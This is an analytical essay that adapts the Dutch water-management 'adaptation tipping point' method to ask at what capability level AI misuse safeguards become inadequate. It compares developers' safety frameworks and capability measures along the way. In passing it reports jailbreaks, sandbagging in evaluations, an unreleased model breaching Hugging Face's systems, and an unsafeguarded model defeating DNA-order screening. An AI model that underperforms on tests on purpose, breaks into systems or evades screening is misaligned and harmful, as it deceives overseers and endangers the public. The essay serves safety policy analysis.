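# Capability Levels at Which AI Misuse Safeguards Stop Being Adequate

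## The question, and the water-management method behind it

An AI misuse safeguard is a measure to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm. Developers and governments worry most about biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, because a single successful attack can hurt a great many people. A general-purpose model uses mostly the same knowledge to help a virology student as it would to help someone start an epidemic, so its developer cannot easily leave that knowledge out and has to control how people use the model.

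Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on how capable the model is. Suppose a filter catches 95 of every 100 requests for help with some dangerous procedure. If the model's advice is no better than a textbook's, the five it misses hardly matter. If the model could take a beginner through the whole procedure, five may be far too many, even though the filter hasn't changed. The filter's capability limit is the level, somewhere between those two models, beyond which the filter no longer keeps risk within the required standard.

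The question is up to what capability level a given safeguard is good enough. People more often ask when dangerous models will arrive and what protection should be ready by then. Answers to that question depend on a forecast of AI progress, and forecasters revise those often, sometimes by years. Dutch water managers had a similar problem with forecasts of sea level, and they found a method that leaves the forecast until last.

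### The four safeguards

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, though, and users keep finding wordings that bring it out. Such a wording is called a jailbreak, or a universal jailbreak if it works for a wide range of harmful requests.

Classifiers are separate models that screen the text going into and out of the main model and block whatever looks dangerous. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. The developer also has to choose how strict to make it, since a stricter classifier catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate users.

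Access controls determine who can use what. A developer may check customers' identities, close the accounts of people who keep probing for dangerous answers, or reserve the riskiest functions for vetted researchers.

Weight security protects a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't block requests with a classifier or close their account, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Developers try to prevent theft by hardening servers, giving few staff access, and capping how much data can leave the network. Developers of open-weight models give up this protection by publishing the weights.

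Each of the four has a capability limit of its own, and there is no reason to expect the limits to lie close together.

### Starting from the policy

The Dutch method grew out of *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland* (Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren, 2008), a report for Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency that runs the country's main waterways. The report surveyed *knikpunten*, roughly "kink points", in the management of the main water system. *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea to international readers. It defined an adaptation tipping point as the magnitude of change at which the current management strategy can no longer meet its objectives. A practical guide to the method from Klimaatadaptatie Nederland (2011), a Dutch portal for climate adaptation, also credits an English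 project, Thames Estuary 2100, which planned flood protection for the Thames as the sea rises.

Most climate impact studies work in the opposite direction, starting with a scenario for greenhouse gas emissions. From it the analyst derives temperature, rainfall and sea level, then river flows and flood levels, and finally damage and measures to prevent it. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* (Klijn, Kreibich and colleagues, 2015) describes how uncertainty grows with each step, until sometimes even the direction of an effect is in doubt. The Dutch meteorological institute declined to attach probabilities to its four climate scenarios, and the scenarios for population and the economy were even less certain. Every few years a new set of scenarios came out, and the analysts had to start again. According to *A history of futures*, a review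 of how Dutch water policy studies have used scenarios, discussion about these updates led to the new approach.

Kwadijk and colleagues started, in their words, from "the opposite end of the effect chain". An analyst using their method first states the policy's objective precisely enough to tell success from failure, such as "keep the yearly probability of a breach in this stretch of dike below the legal standard" rather than "keep the country safe from flooding". Hydrology alone cannot determine where to set that line. PIK's *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing note on the website of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, treats it as a question of how much change and risk a society is willing to accept, and adds that people sometimes respond to a threatened objective by changing it.

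The next step is to choose the variable that puts the objective under pressure. For a storm barrier, this is the height of the sea. For a sandy coast, it is the speed of the rise, because new sand has to arrive fast enough to keep up. Haasnoot's lecture slides *Strategieën voor adaptatie aan een onzekere zeespiegelstijging* (2020) put the critical threshold for the Dutch Wadden Sea, a belt of tidal flats, at a rise of 6 to 10 millimetres a year. On those figures, the flats could survive a rise of 2 metres over a thousand years but drown in a rise of half a metre within thirty, so an analyst who used height as the variable would get both cases wrong.

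Once the objective and variable are fixed, the analyst looks for the value of the variable at which the objective fails, without using dates or scenarios. The analyst takes a model of the water system with today's policy in place and raises the sea level by, say, 20 centimetres, then 40, and so on until the policy falls short. Let x be the variable, R(x) the risk that remains at x under the current policy, and S the highest risk the objective allows. If R rises with x, the tipping point L is the largest x for which R(x) ≤ S.

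The analyst uses scenarios only at this stage. Each scenario gives a path for sea level over time, and the analyst reads off the first year in which the path reaches L. The earliest and latest of these years give the range for when L is reached. PIK illustrates this with a safety standard that fails once the sea is 0.2 metres above its 1990 level, and compares that threshold with the range of projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If the sea rises steadily at 2 millimetres a year, it takes a century to rise 0.2 metres, so the standard fails in 2090. At 5 millimetres a year it takes forty years, so the standard fails in 2030.

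When new projections appear, only this last step has to be redone, and the 0.2 metres stays the same. Klijn and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage. Kwadijk and colleagues report that policy makers also found it useful to hear uncertainty expressed as how long the existing strategy would keep working. A statement such as "this barrier will do until some time between 2050 and 2090" fits into a planning process more easily than a set of four possible climates.

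The term "tipping point" can mislead because in climate science it usually means an abrupt change in nature, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. PIK prefers "turning point" for that reason. There need not be an abrupt change at L, but the existing policy gets progressively worse beyond it, which gives the people in charge reason to look for another.

### What the Dutch found

Kwadijk and colleagues applied the method to flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. Researchers and government bodies have since re-examined these cases with newer figures, and each of the three fails in a different way.

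Flood defence is the part of Dutch water management that foreigners think of. Over 55 per cent of the Netherlands is prone to flooding, and *Flood protection in the Netherlands*, a study by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, puts 60 to 70 per cent of the population and of economic value in the areas at risk. The policy consists almost entirely of maintaining dikes, about 3,000 kilometres of them in the primary system, and pumping sand onto the coast. Klijn and colleagues, drawing partly on their own earlier assessment, report that the country can keep this up for at least several centuries. That assessment's finding applied only if the sea rose no faster than 1.5 metres a century, or 15 millimetres a year, which is well above any rate seen on the Dutch coast in modern times. PBL likewise concluded that the country could cope for many centuries, even in a worst-case scenario.

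That result has two qualifications that matter later for AI. First, continuing a policy may be possible but unwise, and Klijn and colleagues argue that other combinations of measures might do better at lower cost. Second, raising dikes takes time, so a defence that could hold in principle may still come too late. Haasnoot's slides give completion dates of 2145 at the current 25 kilometres a year, 2085 at twice that rate and 2065 at three times. They also show the working life of a measure shrinking from about 65 years to 20 and then to 10 as the sea rises faster.

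The Maeslant barrier in Rotterdam's harbour is a pair of floating gates, each 210 metres wide, that close off the shipping channel during a storm surge. According to the trade site Dutch Water Sector, its builders designed it to close about once a decade. As the sea rises, ordinary storms reach the closing level and the gates shut more often. Haasnoot lists outcomes for this barrier and a second one, on the Eastern Scheldt, at rises of between 1 and 2.1 metres, ranging from three closures a year through 30 and 45 to permanent closure. Planners once expected the Maeslant barrier to need adapting by 2070 if the climate changed quickly. Dutch Water Sector quotes an official warning that, at two metres of rise, permanent closure could become an issue by the end of the century.

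The barrier fails in this case because it meets one objective by sacrificing another. The gates may still keep the water out, and over a million people behind them may be dry, but the port loses its ships.

Fresh water is the least dramatic of the three. The west of the country uses river water for drinking and for flushing salt out of its polders, the drained land below sea level. A higher sea pushes salt water further up the river mouths, especially in dry summers, when the rivers are too low to hold it back. Some years ago, the inlet at Gouda was already becoming too salty to use about once every ten years. Planners expected it to become unreliable around 2050 under the scenarios with faster warming, so a replacement had to be ready well before then. According to Haasnoot's slides, the area needs a permanent alternative supply at 1 metre of sea level rise. Beyond that, more water is needed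 from the IJsselmeer, the big lake in the centre of the country, and at 3 metres the lake has to store twice as much.

Kwadijk and colleagues concluded that climate change and sea level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west than to cause flooding there. An analyst who began with flooding, the most frightening outcome, would have studied the dikes, found that they could cope with centuries of sea level rise, and perhaps stopped there.

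The ordering has held up. In 2019 the Dutch government and its Delta Commissioner, the official in charge of long-term water safety, launched a research programme on sea level rise. For this programme, the research institute Deltares looked for tipping points in the government's preferred strategies for the coastal foundation, flood risk management and the freshwater supply, as the Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level* describes. The programme's intermediate review, in 2023, again found that the rising sea would affect fresh water earlier than flood safety. Its final report, Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), concentrates on those two threats, flooding and the salting of fresh water. So the government has used the method for well over a decade.

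For all of these results, the Dutch researchers assumed that the division of river water between the branches of the Rhine would stay as it is, that added sand would keep the coastline in place, that the legal safety standards would not change and that the barriers would stay open except in storms. If any of these changed, the tipping points would move. In 2013, Haasnoot and co-workers extended the method with "adaptation pathways", maps that show which policies can follow one another as each reaches its tipping point, and which choices rule out others.

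### What carries over to AI

The order of the steps carries over without much strain. The table sets the freshwater case beside a classifier that guards an AI model.

| Step | Fresh water in the western Netherlands | A classifier on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The inlet can take in river water, apart from rare dry spells | The risk of serious misuse stays below a set standard |
| Variable | Sea level, together with river flow | How much the model could contribute to a harmful task if its safeguards failed |
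| Limit | The sea level at which the inlet is too salty too often | The capability level at which the help that leaks past the classifier breaks the standard |
| Date | Read from climate scenarios | Read from forecasts of AI progress |

The method also has the same advantage for AI developers. Forecasts of AI progress change faster than climate scenarios do, but a developer who has worked out a capability limit can keep it when the forecasts change. In one respect, AI developers are better off than Dutch water managers. Klijn and colleagues point out that natural variation hides the effect of climate change on flood levels, so measurements cannot reveal the trend soon enough and planners have to act on projections. A developer can test a finished model before anyone outside uses it and, if the limit is sound, learn that the model exceeds it in time to hold the model back.

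Rotterdam's barrier also has a fairly exact counterpart. Developers can often keep a classifier effective as models become more capable by making it stricter, just as the Dutch can keep Rotterdam dry by shutting the gates more often. But at some point, a stricter classifier blocks so many working biologists and security engineers that the model is no longer useful to them. The classifier has then reached its limit even if it still stops every attack, so an estimate that counted only successful attacks would miss that limit.

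Given the freshwater result, a developer should not assume that a safeguard will fail first against the most feared misuse. A classifier may fail much earlier for cyberattacks, where an attacker's questions look a lot like a defender's, than for biological weapons, where dangerous requests are fairly distinctive. This is a reason to work out a separate limit for each kind of harm.

Several AI developers already publish safety policies with capability thresholds. A typical policy names a level of capability and lists the safeguards that a model must have on reaching it. An analyst using the Dutch method starts with an existing safeguard and works out the capability level at which it stops being adequate. The two approaches should agree, and where they don't, one of them contains a mistake. If somebody can estimate R(x), the Dutch method also shows how far capability can rise past a policy's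 threshold before the listed safeguards become inadequate, and which of them would fail next. The threshold alone gives little of this information.

No published work appears to apply the tipping-point method to AI safeguards by name. The definition of the tipping point, the sequence of steps, and the separation of "how much" from "when" come from Kwadijk and colleagues and the Dutch work that followed. Tests of dangerous capability, tests of resistance to jailbreaks, and graded security levels for weights come from AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators, who made them for other purposes. The new part, which connects the two, is a curve that gives the risk at each capability level with a particular safeguard in place, and the point where that curve crosses the standard. Dutch engineers have checked their version against storms, but nobody has yet had the chance to check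 this one against anything comparable.

### Where the analogy breaks

Sea level is a single quantity measured in metres, and a one-metre rise at the coast adds a metre of water against every dike there. AI capability has no such unit. A new model may write far better code than its predecessor but be hardly any better at explaining why a laboratory culture died, so the "water" has risen against one safeguard but not another. The difference is one of degree, since the Dutch also had to account for river flow and the speed of the rise, but they could measure all their variables in undisputed units.

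The more serious problem with the comparison is that a storm surge reaches the same height whether the dike is five metres tall or ten. Engineers can therefore estimate R(x) from records of old storms and from soil tests, and expect the estimate to hold next year. Attackers, however, look for the weak spot, change their approach when a safeguard improves, and share what they find. A universal jailbreak that took one skilled person three weeks to discover may take the next thousand people a minute each to copy.

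Risk now depends on both the model's capability x and the attackers' effort and skill a, so R(x) becomes R(x, a). The value of a grows with x, because attackers will work harder to get more valuable help. It also depends on the safeguards of both the developer and its competitors, since a strict developer sends some attackers to a laxer competitor and leaves the most determined ones behind. A figure for L is close to meaningless without a statement of which attackers it assumes, and even with one it goes out of date as a changes.

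Water management does offer a partial parallel for the ageing, in the form of sinking ground. In Jakarta, Klijn and colleagues note, the land subsides by around 0.1 metres a year while the sea rises by 0.01, so that an embankment there loses most of its margin to the ground beneath it. A newly published jailbreak does something similar to a safeguard. The model is the same as it was the day before, and the protection is lower. The parallel is limited by speed, because surveyors can track subsidence for decades and a jailbreak arrives overnight. (In the developer's favour, so can a patch, at least for a classifier.)

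The Dutch case does include a human response. Deltas attract people and money, and the more there is behind a dike, the more a breach destroys. In Dutch calculations up to about 2050, economic development adds more to flood risk than climate change does. Analysts can cover this behaviour with a few growth scenarios because homeowners behind a dike are not trying to break it. That method does not work for an opponent who will read about the defence and plan around it.

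Unlike sea-level rise, each increase in AI capability follows from a company's decision to train a model and release it. A developer whose safeguard has reached its limit can therefore choose not to release, an option the Dutch don't have with the North Sea. But holding back achieves much less if a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers can use that one instead.

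Last, the Dutch analysts already had a legal objective before anyone looked for tipping points. It was a safety standard for the dikes, the product of a long political argument after the North Sea flood of 1953. There is no agreed figure of that kind for AI misuse, and without a value for S, the curve has no threshold to cross.

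## The risk standard a safeguard has to meet

A capability limit is the point where risk exceeds a standard, so changing the standard moves the limit even if the model and the safeguard stay the same. AI developers write their own standards. A standard can cap all the harm that people do with the model's help, or only the harm that the model adds to what people could do without it. It can also require the safeguard to withstand a specified class of attacker.

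### One classifier, three limits

Suppose a developer keeps the same classifier against biological misuse while its model improves from version 4 to version 8. Suppose it also knows how many people will die each year in attacks that the model helped with, counting only help that got past the classifier, and how many the same attackers would have killed without the model, using textbooks, search engines and rival models.

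| Version | Deaths a year in attacks with the model's help | Deaths the same attackers would have caused without it | Deaths the model adds | Who gains a dangerous ability from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Beginners |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Beginners |
| 6 | 80 | 45 | 35 | Beginners |
| 7 | 200 | 60 | 140 | Beginners |
| 8 | 500 | 60 | 440 | Beginners and professional teams |

An absolute standard caps total deaths from attacks carried out with the model's help. If the cap is 50 a year, version 5 passes and version 6 fails, so the classifier's capability limit is version 5. A marginal standard caps only the deaths the model adds. Under the same cap, version 6 passes and version 7 fails, so the limit is version 6.

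An attacker-based standard might require that nobody who gains a dangerous ability from the model can reliably get past the classifier. Instead of estimating deaths, the developer hires testers with the attackers' skills and gives them a month to try. The beginners never find a reliable method, while the professionals find one in a week. The classifier therefore passes up to version 7 and fails at version 8, the first version that gives professionals an ability they didn't already have. Version 7 still leads to 200 deaths a year, because so many beginners try that a few get through by luck.

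If R(x) is expected harm, the absolute standard is R(x) ≤ S, as in the Dutch method. If C(x) is the harm the same people would do without the model, the marginal standard is R(x) − C(x) ≤ S. Since C(x) is never negative, the marginal limit cannot be lower than the absolute limit for the same S. The attacker-based limit can be higher or lower than both. If the developer had named a foreign intelligence service as the attacker, the classifier would probably have failed at version 4.

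All three standards have drawbacks. Estimating R(x) means estimating how often very rare attacks succeed, and C(x) depends on what other companies do. If a rival published the weights of a model as good as version 7, C(7) might rise from 60 to 190. The developer's marginal risk would drop from 140 to 10, and the classifier would then be good enough for version 7, although attackers using the model would still kill 200 people a year. The attacker-based standard is the easiest to test, but someone has to guess who the attackers will be.

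### What the companies require

The three largest Western developers mix these approaches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) define each tier by what a model could do without safeguards. The table covers the tiers for biology and cyberattacks from the Anthropic version of July 2026, the OpenAI version of April 2025 and the Google DeepMind version of April 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it by August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

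| Company and tier | What a model at this tier can do | What its safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Protection at least as strong as the existing "ASL-3" measures |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon | At least ASL-3 strength, over a wider range of uses |
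| OpenAI, High, biology | Give beginners meaningful help in making known threats | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants | As for High, biology |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering work without a human | As for High, and also during development |
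| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | As for Critical, biology |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level, chemical to nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | Bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" |
| Google DeepMind, critical level, chemical to nuclear weapons | Help the same attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, with a written safety case |
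| Google DeepMind, critical level, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | The same, with a written safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's name for a package of classifiers, access controls, jailbreak monitoring and security for the model weights.

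Anthropic's policy has no tier for cyberattacks. Its other two tiers cover misaligned AI systems and the automation of research. An analyst who wanted a capability limit for Anthropic's cyber safeguards would need a standard from another source.

In the same document as its own plan, Anthropic also recommends what the whole industry should do at each tier. For novel weapons, it says even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or misuse stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't promise this in its own plan, so a classifier could satisfy the plan and still fall short of the recommendation for the same model.

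Each company decides whether a model has reached a tier by comparing it with a world that has weaker AI or none. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its lower biology tier, Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 for novel weapons, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a model stays in its tier even if rivals release equally capable models.

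The decision to release a model, however, can depend on competitors' safeguards. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it commits in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to first confirm that the risk has really changed and to announce the adjustment. The capability tiers stay the same, but a safeguard can be judged adequate for a more capable model if competitors' safeguards are weaker.

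### Which of these words can become numbers

The descriptions of attackers are the most concrete part. Anthropic's lower tier covers people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its higher tier covers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, who would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. An evaluator can hire testers who match the lower tier and, with more effort and money, approximate the higher one.

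Anthropic's promise that its classifiers will stay at least as robust as its first ones is also testable, since anyone with access can run the same attacks against both. The company set a similar goal for its internal search for jailbreaks, which was to match the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. But a classifier that stays as robust as earlier ones may still be too weak for a more capable model.

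OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no acceptable probability. "Sufficiently minimize" could allow a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, which would make S 50 expected deaths a year. It could also mean a 1 in 1,000 chance, which would make S 5. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also complains that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its account from November, OpenAI adds safety cases to the process, but the test is still whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model.

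Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" comes closest to a formula. It is R(x) − C(x), where C(x) is measured in a world without generative AI. Anyone using it would have to put figures on "severe scale" and "acceptable level", and the company concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Even a numerical standard can leave room for argument. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is not about misuse, depends on whether AI capabilities are improving at double their earlier pace. If effective computing power for AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, the threshold corresponds to about 81-fold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined non-public company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was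 low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Replacing a safeguard before it fails

A developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model is and may have to choose safeguards before it finds out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed a model to be released under the older ASL-2 protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed ASL-3 protections. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. It had ruled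 this out for earlier models but couldn't for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections.

The replacement was ready because Anthropic had started early. In October 2024, about seven months before it activated the protections, it published a plan for four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks.

Under this kind of precaution, the older safeguard has a lower capability limit. Suppose it is adequate up to 60 on a 100-point scale, and the tests can be wrong by up to 8 points in either direction. A model that scores 53 might really be at 61. The developer can rule out a crossing only for models that score below 52, so it has to replace the safeguard at that score. The working limit is T − e, where T is the threshold and e is the largest likely error. If the tests were twice as accurate, e would fall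 to 4 and the limit would rise to 56.

The working limit can also fall as models outgrow the tests, because e gets larger. The developer then has to act at a lower measured capability, even though T has not changed. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research at the time, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked.

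If a model is really at 50, precaution means that some of its users will face a stricter classifier than they need. I still think introducing the classifier too early is the less serious mistake, because it blocks some legitimate biology questions, while introducing it too late could contribute to an epidemic.

OpenAI acted on the same reasoning in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, less than four weeks later, that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

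### Requirements that rise inside a tier

Risk rises more or less continuously, so it can grow a lot within a single tier. In the invented example, the attacker-based standard puts versions 4 to 7 in one tier, and the developer can use the same classifier for all of them, even though expected deaths rise across them from 10 a year to 200.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, addresses this problem by recommending that developers specify how safeguard requirements strengthen as biological uplift, the improvement in a person's chances of success, increases within a tier. Under the absolute standard of 50 deaths, and assuming that deaths are proportional to the help that leaks through, the developer would have to cut leakage by more than a third at version 6 and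 by three quarters at version 7. It would know this before either version existed, which is better than finding out at the next threshold.

Other recommendations in the GovAI paper would make such a rule easier to check. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, including how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests, and would judge adequacy separately for each way of offering a model. Vetted researchers may get a version with a looser classifier than the public version has, and the two versions can have different capability limits. The paper also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for classifiers, access controls and monitoring into one grade showing which attackers a deployment can withstand.

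That is a sensible direction, but a grade cannot replace the standard, because somebody still has to decide which attackers matter at which level of uplift. A composite grade could also hide a weak part. For example, an excellent classifier doesn't help if an attacker can buy a verified account that is exempt from it. The report is a proposal that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it describes its framework as preliminary.

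### Moving the standard

The capability limit depends on S, and the company could choose an S that any safeguard will meet. A sceptic may say that the limit therefore isn't a finding, which is partly right. The Potsdam note on turning points allowed for people changing a threatened objective, and they may have good reasons to do so. A farming district, for example, might decide that it can live with brackish water for two more weeks a year. But changing S moves only the crossing point, not the curve R(x). If a developer published its estimate of the curve, anyone who disagreed with its standard could read off the limit for their own.

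The objection is stronger for AI than for Dutch dikes, where the law sets the standard. An AI company sets its own standard, measures its own model against it and earns money from releasing the model.

Anthropic has narrowed its standards more than once. In the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It said the danger at this tier came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

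The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now calls its stricter requirements recommendations for the industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

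The problem with this argument is that every developer can make it at the same time. If three companies each have a model like version 7 and each points to the other two, each can truthfully say that it adds little risk. None ever reaches its marginal limit, and the 200 deaths a year continue. The argument is also a better reason not to pause than a reason not to strengthen safeguards, because a company can often install a stricter classifier without falling behind.

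Anthropic committed to publishing an analysis of its competitors if it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also promised to delay development if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. That promise applies only to models past the threshold for automated AI research, so it would not cover a model that reached only the biological tiers.

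Companies can also tighten their standards. In November 2026, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, partly to improve protection of the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the change. Under the stricter standard, the existing protection was adequate only up to a lower capability level than it had been the month before, and the company accepted a delay of at least six weeks to strengthen it.

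## Measuring capability on a scale where a limit can be marked

A risk standard sets how much harm is too much. To say when a safeguard will no longer meet that standard, an analyst also needs a scale for measuring each new model's capability. Many AI scales already exist, but most were designed to compare products or track progress, and a scale can do that well and still be useless for marking a capability limit.

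### What the scale has to do

A higher score should mean that the model could help an attacker do more harm, so a model that has improved only at writing sonnets should not score higher. The scale also needs room above the current model's score. If a test has 100 questions and the current model answers 97 correctly, the next model could be twice as useful to an attacker and gain at most three points. Nobody could mark a limit between those two models, because a score can vary by that much from one run to the next.

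Evaluators also have to test the unsafeguarded model, meaning the same model without refusals or filters, because a capability limit concerns what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, examined several versions of OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. One test measures whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past the screening software that suppliers use. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions with full safeguards refused every request, and the version without any scored 69.8 per cent. An evaluator with only the public version could not have measured this capability.

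Even after its refusals are removed, a model's score depends on the prompts and software tools around it, which developers call a scaffold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the text that the older scaffold had needed. Criminals have more than two weeks to make such improvements, and a hurried evaluation nearly always underestimates what a model can do. A developer that subtracts a margin for test error from its threshold should therefore allow for further gains.

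A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Institute's researchers found that models could sandbag when told to. They had not caught any model released up to October 2025 doing so unprompted, but their detection methods became less accurate on harder tasks.

### General indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model uses the pattern of scores to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so the scale can keep rising as long as people write harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model of that name a score of 167. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126.

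The index leaves room for higher scores, but it is only loosely related to harm. If a developer marks a classifier's limit at 160, a new model might reach 165 by getting better at mathematics, with no change in what it could tell a would-be poisoner. A model could also have a high index and know little about viruses if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can stop a model from learning harmful skills while it keeps useful ones.

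In practice, skills tend to improve together. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* compares models' abilities in hacking and biology and predicts that biology will follow the path hacking took up to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind critical infrastructure. A jump in a general index is therefore a reason to look more closely at the dangerous skills, but it doesn't measure them.

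General indices also favour tasks that a computer can mark. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. It warned that the index covered easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real gains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Length of tasks

METR's own measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. METR has models attempt over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to their successes and failures, and reads off the length at which the curve passes 50 or 80 per cent. In simplified form, the curve is

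p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at 40 hours and b at 1, the model succeeds four times in five on tasks of 10 hours. If the curve holds that far out, it succeeds one time in ten on tasks of 360 hours.

The level of reliability that matters depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a network can often retry many times and may accept one success in ten. But someone growing a virus can lose weeks with each failure, so the 80 per cent horizon is a better guide to what that person could do.

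Hours are easier to interpret than index points, and a scale in hours has no upper limit in principle. But extending it requires someone to write longer tasks and find out how long they take a person. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the collection, no tasks remain near the length at which it would fail half the time (its time horizon), so the estimate of that length depends on the analyst's assumptions. METR warned in 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error. By March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older ones.

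METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks in the new collection that take a person about a working week. That is well past 16 hours, and the longer tasks should make such measurements more trustworthy. Still, METR could only estimate how long some of the tasks take a human, and any error in those estimates causes an error in the time horizon.

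For the update, METR also gave models work that needs judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do on real research tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks.

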